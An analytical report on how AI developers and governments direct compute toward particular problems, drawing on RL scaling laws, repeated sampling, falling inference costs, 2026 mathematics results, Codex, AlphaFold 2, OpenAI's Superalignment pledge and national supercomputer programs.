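Unreliable checks also reduce the supply of practice material. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled checkable problems in six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They kept about 54,000 of 162,000 mathematics problems but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. Science answers are often open-ended, so they used a small language model to judge them. They also filtered the science questions more strictly because neither the questions nor the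 judge was fully reliable.

Developers can also train on tasks that have no automatic check by using a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good an answer is. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics with automatic checks. On open-ended tasks, training with automatic checks soon stopped helping, while training with reward models brought larger gains. The models were small and answered without long reasoning, but the result suggests that a good enough reward model can replace an exact check.

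### How far practice can go

Khatri and colleagues measured the return on reinforcement learning compute with a formula for R, the share of unseen problems that a model solves:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share it solves at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, B was about 2:

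| Reinforcement learning compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One third of C_mid | 10% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| 3 times C_mid | 90% |
| 10 times C_mid | 99% |

Most of the improvement comes as compute rises ninefold, from a third of C_mid to three times C_mid. After that, more practice of the same kind adds almost nothing. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the formula fitted to the first half accurately predicted the second half.

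A developer has to change something else to get past the ceiling. Letting the model write longer solutions raised it, and so did using a more precise number format in the model's last layer, which took the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Aimed compute and general compute therefore work best together, and a developer that uses its compute only for practice soon reaches the limits of its base model.

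The relationship between compute and performance depends on the task. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games and rated them with Elo, the chess rating system. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, and the gains did not level off within the range used to fit the scaling law. On the usual chess scale, a 224-point advantage means winning about 78% of the time. But in one game, as compute grew, the best model size temporarily moved opposite to the expected direction, and the researchers doubt that such regular laws exist for every task.

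### Does practice in one field help another?

A developer's choice of field would matter less if practice in mathematics also made models better at medicine and law, but the evidence so far for this kind of transfer is mixed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on one field at a time, using 3,000 problems from each. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training problems came from other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program would do only when they trained on those tasks. The researchers think pre-training covers mathematics, coding and science much better, so a little practice of any kind brings out what the model already knows.

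Mathematics looks like the most useful field for models to practice. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates the minimum accuracy that training guarantees, practicing mathematics improved models' performance in every other field tested. Practicing database queries helped least in other fields and made models slightly worse at mathematics.

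The benefit isn't reliable, though. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 48,000 mathematics problems to a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse.

Reinforcement learning may mainly change which strategies a model prefers. After training, the average number of different strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A strategy that works in mathematics helps elsewhere only if it also suits the new task, and otherwise it can displace a better one. Training may also have taught the model new strategies, since about 13% of its answers used one that the original model hadn't tried in 16 attempts at the same question.

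These experiments all used models far smaller than frontier models, which may transfer skills between fields better. If frontier models don't, a developer that has its models practice mostly mathematics and coding will see them improve sooner in those fields and lag in fields with little pre-training text.

### Many attempts at one problem

Developers can aim compute most narrowly after training, by having a finished model work on a single problem for a long time. The simplest way is to try repeatedly. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

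1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer with enough chips can turn a 1% chance of solving a problem into near certainty by making many independent attempts. If each attempt has a small probability p of success, reaching a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts, so a problem with one-tenth the chance of success per attempt needs ten times the compute.

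Real problems differ widely in p. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model solved 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.44% in 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, the formula predicts that the model would have reached 98.44% in fewer than 250 attempts. Most of the additional attempts were needed because the remaining problems had much lower success rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a study that traces this pattern to a long tail of very hard problems.

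A correct answer among 10,000 is useful only if someone can find it. Choosing one at random is no more likely to succeed than making a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer fails when the correct one is rare, which is when extra attempts matter most.

Imperfect checks run into a similar problem. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

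p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions, an accepted answer is correct about half the time when 1% of the model's attempts are correct, but only about 1% of the time when 0.01% are. Spending more compute on further attempts doesn't make an accepted answer any more likely to be correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this argument about software tests and AI judges, both of which sometimes pass wrong solutions.

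*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. But a trained selection method still picked the correct answer on about 38% of problems, so the extra attempts brought almost no benefit.

A reliable check can also help a model improve its failed attempts. In *Magenta* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters used error reports from a proof checker to revise its failed arguments and eventually solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used the most tokens on the harder problems, 3 and 6. When a model uses earlier failures to guide new attempts, those attempts aren't independent, and the model can succeed much sooner than the formula predicts.

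Reinforcement learning can make a model less suitable for this kind of search. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that it often raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original Qwen model rarely solved, that share instead rose from 34% to 51%. More pre-training seems a safer way to improve a long search. In an experiment with chess models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that more pre-training consistently raised success over many attempts.

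### How much earlier can money buy a result?

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, by Roodman and Bye's estimate. If a result costs P today, it will cost P/13^t after t years. A buyer willing to pay k times as much as everyone else can therefore have it t years earlier, where 13^t = k, or

t = ln k / ln 13

Spending ten times more brings the result forward by about 0.9 years, and spending a hundred times more by about 1.8. The advantage is smaller when costs fall quickly, because the others don't have to wait as long:

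| Yearly fall in cost | Years gained by spending 10 times more | Years gained by spending 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (average) | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 16- to 19-fold (mathematics) | 0.8 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| 7- to 10-fold (games and puzzles) | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| 5-fold (low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*) | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The 13-fold average probably overstates how much sooner extra spending reaches a given score, because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches it. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later, spending ten times more reaches the score about 0.6 years earlier, and spending a hundred times more reaches it about 1.4 years earlier.

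Each further step is also much more expensive. Suppose most buyers would wait until a result costs $1 million. At the average rate, paying $10 million gets it 0.9 years sooner for an extra $9 million, or $10 million per year gained. Paying $100 million gets it another 0.9 years sooner, at $100 million per year gained. Paying that much makes sense only when a delay would cause very large losses, as with a fix for a dangerous security flaw.

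The formula assumes that spending more now can substitute for better methods developed later. This was true of the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per puzzle to score 88%, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article published a year later. People could solve the same puzzles for about $5 each, so OpenAI had reached that score before it was economical.

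Spending more money couldn't have produced that result in 2023. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* credits o3's success to its new design and says that more compute wouldn't have got GPT-4 there. GPT-4's p, as used in the table of attempts, was close to zero. A buyer can't tell from the formula which situation applies, and for an unsolved problem nobody may know until someone solves it.

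The assumption can also fail because part of the fall in cost comes from newly trained models, and a customer can't match a new model by buying more time on an old one. Larger training runs would soon need more compute than the industry can supply. GPT-6 Astra's training run reportedly used 10^27 FLOP. A run a hundred times larger would have occupied all the world's AI chips, as of January 2026, for more than six months at 40% utilization.

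Even where the formula works, costs may not keep falling this fast. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the example of a task whose cost falls from $50,000 to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The paper also notes that the decline could slow, since models can shrink only so far before they are too small to do the task. A slower decline would make early spending more valuable, because everyone else would have to wait longer for the price to fall.

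### When the test is slower than the chips

Some problems remain slow however much compute a developer has, because each test needs a laboratory, a patient or a growing season. A plant breeder who wants to know how a new wheat variety copes with drought has to grow it through one. Drug development is the most important example. The round numbers below are illustrative, but close to industry averages from the 2010s:

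| Stage | What it tests | Time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Whether a compound is worth trying in people | 4 years | – |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in a few dozen people | 2 years | 50% |
| Phase 2 | Signs that the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.5 years | 30% |
| Phase 3 | Benefits and risks, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.5 years | 60% |
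| Regulator's review | The evidence from the trials | 1 year | 90% |

The whole process takes 14 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9). Even if unlimited compute made the first stage instant, a new drug would still take ten years.

Repeated attempts help in drug trials too, but they require patients and money instead of chips. A company that put 12 unrelated drugs into trials at once would have a 64% chance of at least one approval, but it would still wait ten years and need 12 sets of volunteers.

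Compute could contribute more to drug development if it were used to choose better drugs to test. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, from 30% to 60%, twice as many would reach patients, but each would take just as long to get there. To achieve this, AI would have to predict which drugs work in people, and the trials that could provide the data for those predictions are the slow step.

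Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues in a podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology that medicine is short of experiments rather than intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, but approvals of new treatments have stayed roughly flat. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more publications don't necessarily mean better ideas about what to test. Her stronger point is that biology, unlike physics or mathematics, has no known set of rules from which a computer could simulate a trial.

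The interview also discusses the hope of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. Given the times in the table, a drug that AI designed on the first day of that period would barely reach patients by the end of it. AI might make a century's worth of discoveries in that time, but the resulting treatments couldn't all be approved unless trials also got much shorter. Trials can sometimes be shortened. In 2020, vaccine makers overlapped the phases of their COVID-19 trials and had results within a year, partly because the infection was spreading fast enough to show quickly whether the vaccines worked. But a trial that measures how long cancer patients survive has to follow them long enough to find out.

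Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical parts of research will advance less than the digital parts by the end of the decade, though it expects strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks. One way is to learn from past tests. Javorsky gives the example of toxicity, where records of how thousands of compounds affected people let AI predict whether a new one is likely to be safe. Each prediction takes seconds, so a developer with more compute can screen many more candidates. But this works only because earlier researchers ran the slow experiments, and the predictions are least reliable for compounds unlike any they tested.

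## Has the allocation of compute changed which capabilities came first?

By November 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, while new drugs still had to go through years of trials. Mathematics may have come first because developers gave it more compute. Or it may have improved first because computers can check proofs, and developers then put compute where it was already producing results.

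To tell whether the allocation of compute changed which capabilities came first, we need to know how much compute each field received, what else changed at the same time, and how soon each capability would have arrived anyway. Companies rarely publish this information, but a few cases include enough detail to test the idea.

### Mathematics benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level problems, some of which can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

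OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, but that access evidently didn't help GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute went into this improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, but doesn't say how much of that work was on mathematics. If SemiAnalysis is right that the GPT-5 series used the same base model as GPT-4o, the early rise to 13% didn't require a new base model.

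Simply making more attempts doesn't seem to explain much. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath's easier tiers 32 times, and it solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs.

Older models offer some evidence that developers targeted mathematics. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis of MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge exam, on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems:

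| | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (MATH Level 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain shared by all developers | 7.5x | 11x |
| Spread in efficiency between models | 41x | 186x |
| Compute's share of the top model's score, first and last periods | 77% and 88% | 75% and 73% |

In mathematics, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 186 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after allowing for who made the models and when. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

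The difference between 11 and 7.5 is weak evidence for this, because it equals only about three months of growth in training compute at fivefold a year, and the 7.5 changes a lot depending on which models are included. The spread is more convincing, because developers that train some models specially for mathematics would produce this pattern. But a noisier test would also produce it, since the method treats all unexplained variation as differences in efficiency. The data also exclude reasoning models, which are trained much more on problems with checkable answers.

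### Open problems

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often paper titles and abstracts mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Binder thinks AI models' mathematical skill is largely a side effect of training that companies fund for the sake of coding and other commercial work.

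If companies had determined the order by concentrating compute on famous problems, the most famous ones should have been solved first. Five of the ten most famous were solved, compared with about 32% of those ranked 31 to 300. But at a 32% success rate, five or more out of ten would be solved by chance about one time in five. The extra effort may have helped, but ten problems are too few to show it.

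Companies have disclosed how many tokens their models wrote for some results. The table prices these tokens at $50 per million, GPT-6 Astra's public price according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). All the models were unreleased, so the true costs could be quite different.

| Result | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, August 2026 | 31 million | $1,550 |
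| Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | About 6 billion | $300,000 |
| OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | About 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Not disclosed | – |

The first figure comes from Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the second from Anthropic, and the third from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Fermat project translated a known proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so its cost was for checking a proof rather than finding one.

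### How OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that two of the seven had been solved. It also had a new internal model that was much better at mathematics, so it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones.

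Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution 88 hours after the effort began, proving that the equations can break down.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Binder estimates $2.7 million and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That amount of compute is slightly more than Chinchilla's training compute and about 24,000 times the average for nine other problems that AI solved. But at $2 an hour per chip, $2.7 million would rent only about 15,000 H100s for the 88 hours, less than 1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

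This is the best-documented case of a company moving compute to a chosen problem and solving it, but compute wasn't the only thing that changed. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI had tried other major problems with GPT-6 Astra and failed, so the newer model probably mattered a lot. The rumor also suggested that a solution was within reach, and OpenAI moved its agents only after work on the easier problem had shown where they were likely to succeed.

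Without OpenAI's effort, the solution might have come only a few months later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they had a breakthrough on August 15. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on November 20. That was 11 weeks after OpenAI's agents finished, but OpenAI's proof had been public since September, so Alpöge and Buckmaster may have learned from it.

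### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. He had found it with Claude but didn't say how much compute they used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that they used at least 1,000 times as much as the blog's author had used on a smaller problem. The author had spent $1,300, so the guess implies at least $1.3 million.

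The published proof contains 17.4 million lines of Lean. At roughly 15 tokens a line, writing it once would take about 260 million tokens and cost $13,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The rest of the cost depends on how much failed work came before the final version, which nobody outside Anthropic knows.

New ideas mattered as well. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them very recent. Near the end, by his account, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16. An attempt on the hypothesis in August had produced only the partial result in the table, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques used in that attempt to lead to a full proof.

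It is very hard to say when the proof would have come without AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected one around 2035. But another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. AI may have brought the result forward by only a year or two if that draft can be completed, or by a decade or more if it can't.

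*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, compares models more fairly by giving each the same budget of $300 per problem. It uses 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). If it used its full budget, each solution cost about $10,000, around 90 times the $110 that Binder estimates for the average successful attempt. Most of the difference presumably comes from failures, which Binder's average leaves out. A company that wants one particular problem solved may have to pay for many failed attempts.

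### Coding

Coding provides better evidence that directing compute at a capability can make it arrive sooner. In 2021 OpenAI reported that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a further 100 billion tokens, mostly of public code. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, while the same-sized model without this training solved none.

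By the 6ND rule, the extra training took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the compute used for the full GPT-3. Using it to train on more general text would probably have achieved little, because the full GPT-3 couldn't solve the problems either. The choice of training data therefore made a large difference, but it depended on millions of programmers having already published their code.

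Since then, the companies have devoted more compute to coding because it brings in revenue, its output can be tested automatically, and they need programmers themselves. Revenue can't explain the first advance, because GitHub Copilot, the product built on Codex, didn't start charging individuals until June 2022, though OpenAI may have expected the revenue.

Fields with only some of these attractions help to separate their effects. Few customers pay for proofs, but mathematics has automatic checks and improved extremely fast. AI research is what developers have most reason to automate for their own use, but many research ideas take long experiments to test, and agents have so far struggled to invent new training methods. This suggests that automatic checks matter more than either of the other two attractions. The comparison is imperfect because, if Binder is right that mathematical skill is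 a side effect of commercial training, coding revenue helped pay for the progress in mathematics too.

Companies with different priorities get different results, but the differences are fairly small. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On the software version, it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Artificial Analysis also put Fable 5.1 ahead on its index of coding agents, by 70 to 67.

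If the software version rises as fast as the main index, about 14 points a year, Anthropic's three-point lead equals a little under three months of progress. The company's concentration on coding may have produced that lead, but better methods or training data could have too.

### Biology

AlphaFold 2 shows that a major capability can arrive with very little compute. In 2020, Google's DeepMind entered it in CASP, a competition to predict protein shapes before laboratories publish them. For about two-thirds of the proteins, its predictions were roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements.

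DeepMind trained the final model for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3, which is 64 chips. Each chip can do about 1.23 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilization, that comes to:

64 × (11 × 86,400 seconds) × (1.23 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

At Google's list price of about $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost a customer about $34,000. More recent biological models have used much more compute, but still far less than language models released in the same year:

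| Year | Biological model | Training compute (FLOP) | Language model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) | 3 × 10^21 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 to 100 |
| 2024 | ESM3 (protein design) | 1.1 × 10^24 | Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1 to 35 |
| 2025 | Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.2 × 10^24 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 to 230 |

AlphaFold 2 had an unusually good dataset, the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories had deposited about 170,000 protein structures over five decades. The archive's American managers have estimated that determining one structure again would cost about $100,000. At that rate, replacing the data would cost $17 billion, about 500,000 times the cost of the final training run. CASP also gave researchers a clear target and an independent check every two years.

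The $34,000 excludes DeepMind's experiments, which surely cost many times more. But even if the experiments took 99 times as much compute as the final run, the whole project would have used only about as much as GPT-3's training run. DeepMind also had a strong team and new ideas for the network's design. Other groups had access to the same data, so data alone didn't produce AlphaFold 2.

Researchers led by David Baker at the University of Washington published a model that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy about eight months after the competition. They would have needed longer without what DeepMind had said about AlphaFold 2's design, but their success still suggests that the method was scarcer than the chips.

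Compute can't explain why protein structure prediction came so early. ESM3 and Evo 2 each used hundreds of times as much compute as AlphaFold 2, and neither has yet solved a problem of similar importance. They also attempt broader tasks, which have no equivalent of CASP for judging whether they have succeeded.

### Safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to use the compute over four years. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would build an AI system that could do alignment research, then run that system at a very large scale.

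Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20%.

The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so it was smaller than it sounds. A fifth of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2023 was 14,000 to 28,000 H100 equivalents, or about 1% to 2% of its capacity two years later. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over the four years, the team would have had only a quarter as much at any time. But "secured" could have included chips on order, which would make the promise larger.

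In August 2024, Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. Twenty percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 350,000 H100 equivalents, at least 12 times the original promise. But this version of the commitment is easier to meet, because safety efforts can include routine testing and filtering of products as well as research on future systems.

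Outsiders can't check either version, because the companies' published accounts don't show how much research compute goes to safety.

It is harder to judge whether the missing compute delayed safety research. Leike's complaint is direct evidence that the shortage slowed some experiments. But nobody has a quick and reliable test of whether a system smarter than its makers is safe, so the team might have had trouble turning more compute into progress. Safety research may have lagged because it got little compute, because its results are hard to check, or both.

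### Does compute follow progress?

The main rival explanation is that data and automatic checks determine which capabilities come first, and companies send compute wherever it works. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test." Williams says the skill may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Both views are consistent with capabilities arriving in an order that depends mainly on how easily each field can be tested.

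AlphaFold 2 and the way OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes support this explanation. Codex is evidence that allocation matters too, because otherwise similar models differed greatly after one was trained on code. Both explanations can be true, since checks and data may determine which fields are ready to improve, while companies decide which of those improve first.

An experiment could measure the two effects. A developer would start with copies of one base model and choose fields with similar amounts of training data, some easy to check and some hard. It would randomly give half the fields in each group ten times as much practice compute as the rest, then compare how much the models improved.

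An experiment could give fields where answers are hard to check ten times as much compute as fields where they are easy to check. If the hard-to-check fields improved faster, allocation could substantially change the order in which capabilities arrive. If the easy-to-check fields still improved faster, checkability would be the better explanation. Using small models would make the experiment affordable, although the result might not hold for frontier models.

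Past changes in allocation are weak evidence of its effect, because companies usually move compute for reasons connected to expected progress or revenue, as OpenAI did when it closed Sora. The security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 may be an exception, because they moved chips to other models for reasons that had little to do with how promising the research was. OpenAI could compare how quickly the projects that gained and lost chips progressed before and after the restrictions, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

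## How do governments steer compute toward chosen problems?

Companies own most of the world's AI chips and decide how to use them. A government that wants more compute to go to drug discovery or cyberdefense can give researchers time on public machines, control who may buy chips, or restrict what companies do with the chips they have. Sastry and colleagues examined these options in 2024, along with a joint international project modeled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European governments share.

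Sastry and colleagues base their case for steering on the falling cost of AI. Anything a frontier model can do today, including anything dangerous, will eventually be possible on hardware too cheap and common to monitor. They suggest giving large amounts of compute to defensive work, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, so that defenses exist before the threats become cheap. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a government that spends a hundred times as much as an attacker can afford gets a head start of about 1.8 years, assuming the defense needs no more compute than the attack. They also warn that extra compute is wasted without people who can use it.

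### Time on national supercomputers

The US Department of Energy has given outside researchers time on its largest computers for about twenty years, through a competition called INCITE. INCITE allocates up to 60% of the time on two machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). Researchers from universities, government laboratories and companies can apply.

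Applicants to the Department of Energy's INCITE program ask for node-hours. A node-hour is one hour on one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, each of which has four AI chips on Frontier and six on Aurora. ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access* puts the usual award at 500,000 to 1 million node-hours and reports that applicants must show a compelling need for the machine and the ability to use it. According to Teknovation.biz, expert reviewers then judge scientific merit and computational readiness. The department publishes the call in April and names the winners in November, and they can start in January. Argonne National Laboratory says 10% of the computing time goes to researchers within ten years of their doctorate.

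A smaller program, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), gives out another 20% to 30% of the computing time. It favors the department's own priorities, such as energy technology and national emergencies, so it steers compute more directly than INCITE does.

Because INCITE emphasizes need, it favors good problems that require an enormous computer, and those aren't always the problems where compute does the most good. AlphaFold 2's final training run would have taken only about 1,400 node-hours on Frontier at 40% utilization. Even if experiments had taken another 99 times that amount, the project would have needed far less than a normal INCITE award.

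### From application to finished model

In mid-2022, a group led by Irina Rish at the University of Montreal, with the nonprofits EleutherAI and LAION, applied to INCITE for supercomputer time to train general-purpose AI models. They won an award that autumn and started using Summit, Frontier's predecessor, in 2023.

By then ChatGPT had come out, and Meta had released LLaMA, a strong language model that companies weren't allowed to use commercially. Rish's group teamed up with a startup, Together, to try to reproduce LLaMA openly, using 3,072 of Summit's chips. In June 2023, about a year after the application, they released RedPajama-INCITE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

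Training took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which had come out three months earlier. The base model scored slightly below the LLaMA model of the same size. The team attributed this partly to Summit's chips, a 2017 design that didn't support the number format most developers used to keep training stable.

The reviewers had backed a capable team with a broad aim. In mid-2022 nobody could have described the project the team eventually carried out, so an award tied to a detailed plan might have produced something obsolete.

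A wait of several months for computing time matters less in slow-moving fields than in AI, where frontier training compute more than doubles during the wait. The behavior of cosmic rays, for example, won't change in that time. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* lists an award to Drummond Fielding of Cornell University to study how cosmic rays travel, with 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 200,000 on Aurora in 2024. Argonne lists another 600,000 on Frontier for the work in 2025.

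### How big the public machines are

The table converts several public resources into H100 equivalents using the chips' published speeds. The figures describe the machines as of 2025.

| Public resource | AI chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier (US) | 37,600 from AMD | 14,600 |
| Aurora (US) | 63,700 from Intel | 54,000 |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | 5,448 from Nvidia, 1,024 from Intel | 6,300 |
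| Jupiter (Germany, part of Europe's AI factories) | 24,000 from Nvidia | 24,000 |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 of various makes | 38,000, if they average an H100 |
| For comparison: Colossus 2 (private) | – | 1.5 million |

The public resources add up to about 137,000 H100e, or 9% of Colossus 2. This comparison understates Frontier's capacity for physics simulations, which is what Oak Ridge bought it for. These simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI does, and at that precision a Frontier chip is about 40% faster than an H100. The list also leaves out some large machines, including El Capitan, which the US uses for nuclear weapons research. But even twice the public total would be only about 18% of Colossus 2.

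Government programs differ in how they choose who gets compute. Europe's AI factories, a network of 19 sites by late 2025, give startups and small companies free computing time and answer small requests within days. The US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since January 2024, combines government machines with chips and cloud credits that companies donate, and divides them among hundreds of academic projects. Both programs widen access to compute but give little direction on what people should use it for.

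India's support for Indian-language models is a fairly clear case of a government assigning compute to a chosen problem, although the market would probably have produced such models eventually. Besides subsidizing chips for general use, which brought the average price below a dollar an hour, India held a competition for models that work in Indian languages. In April 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam, which got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. Sarvam presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

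Britain plans to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. In the US, the Department of Energy announced a machine called Solstice in October 2025, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each is as fast as the chips in a GB200, Solstice will have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now.

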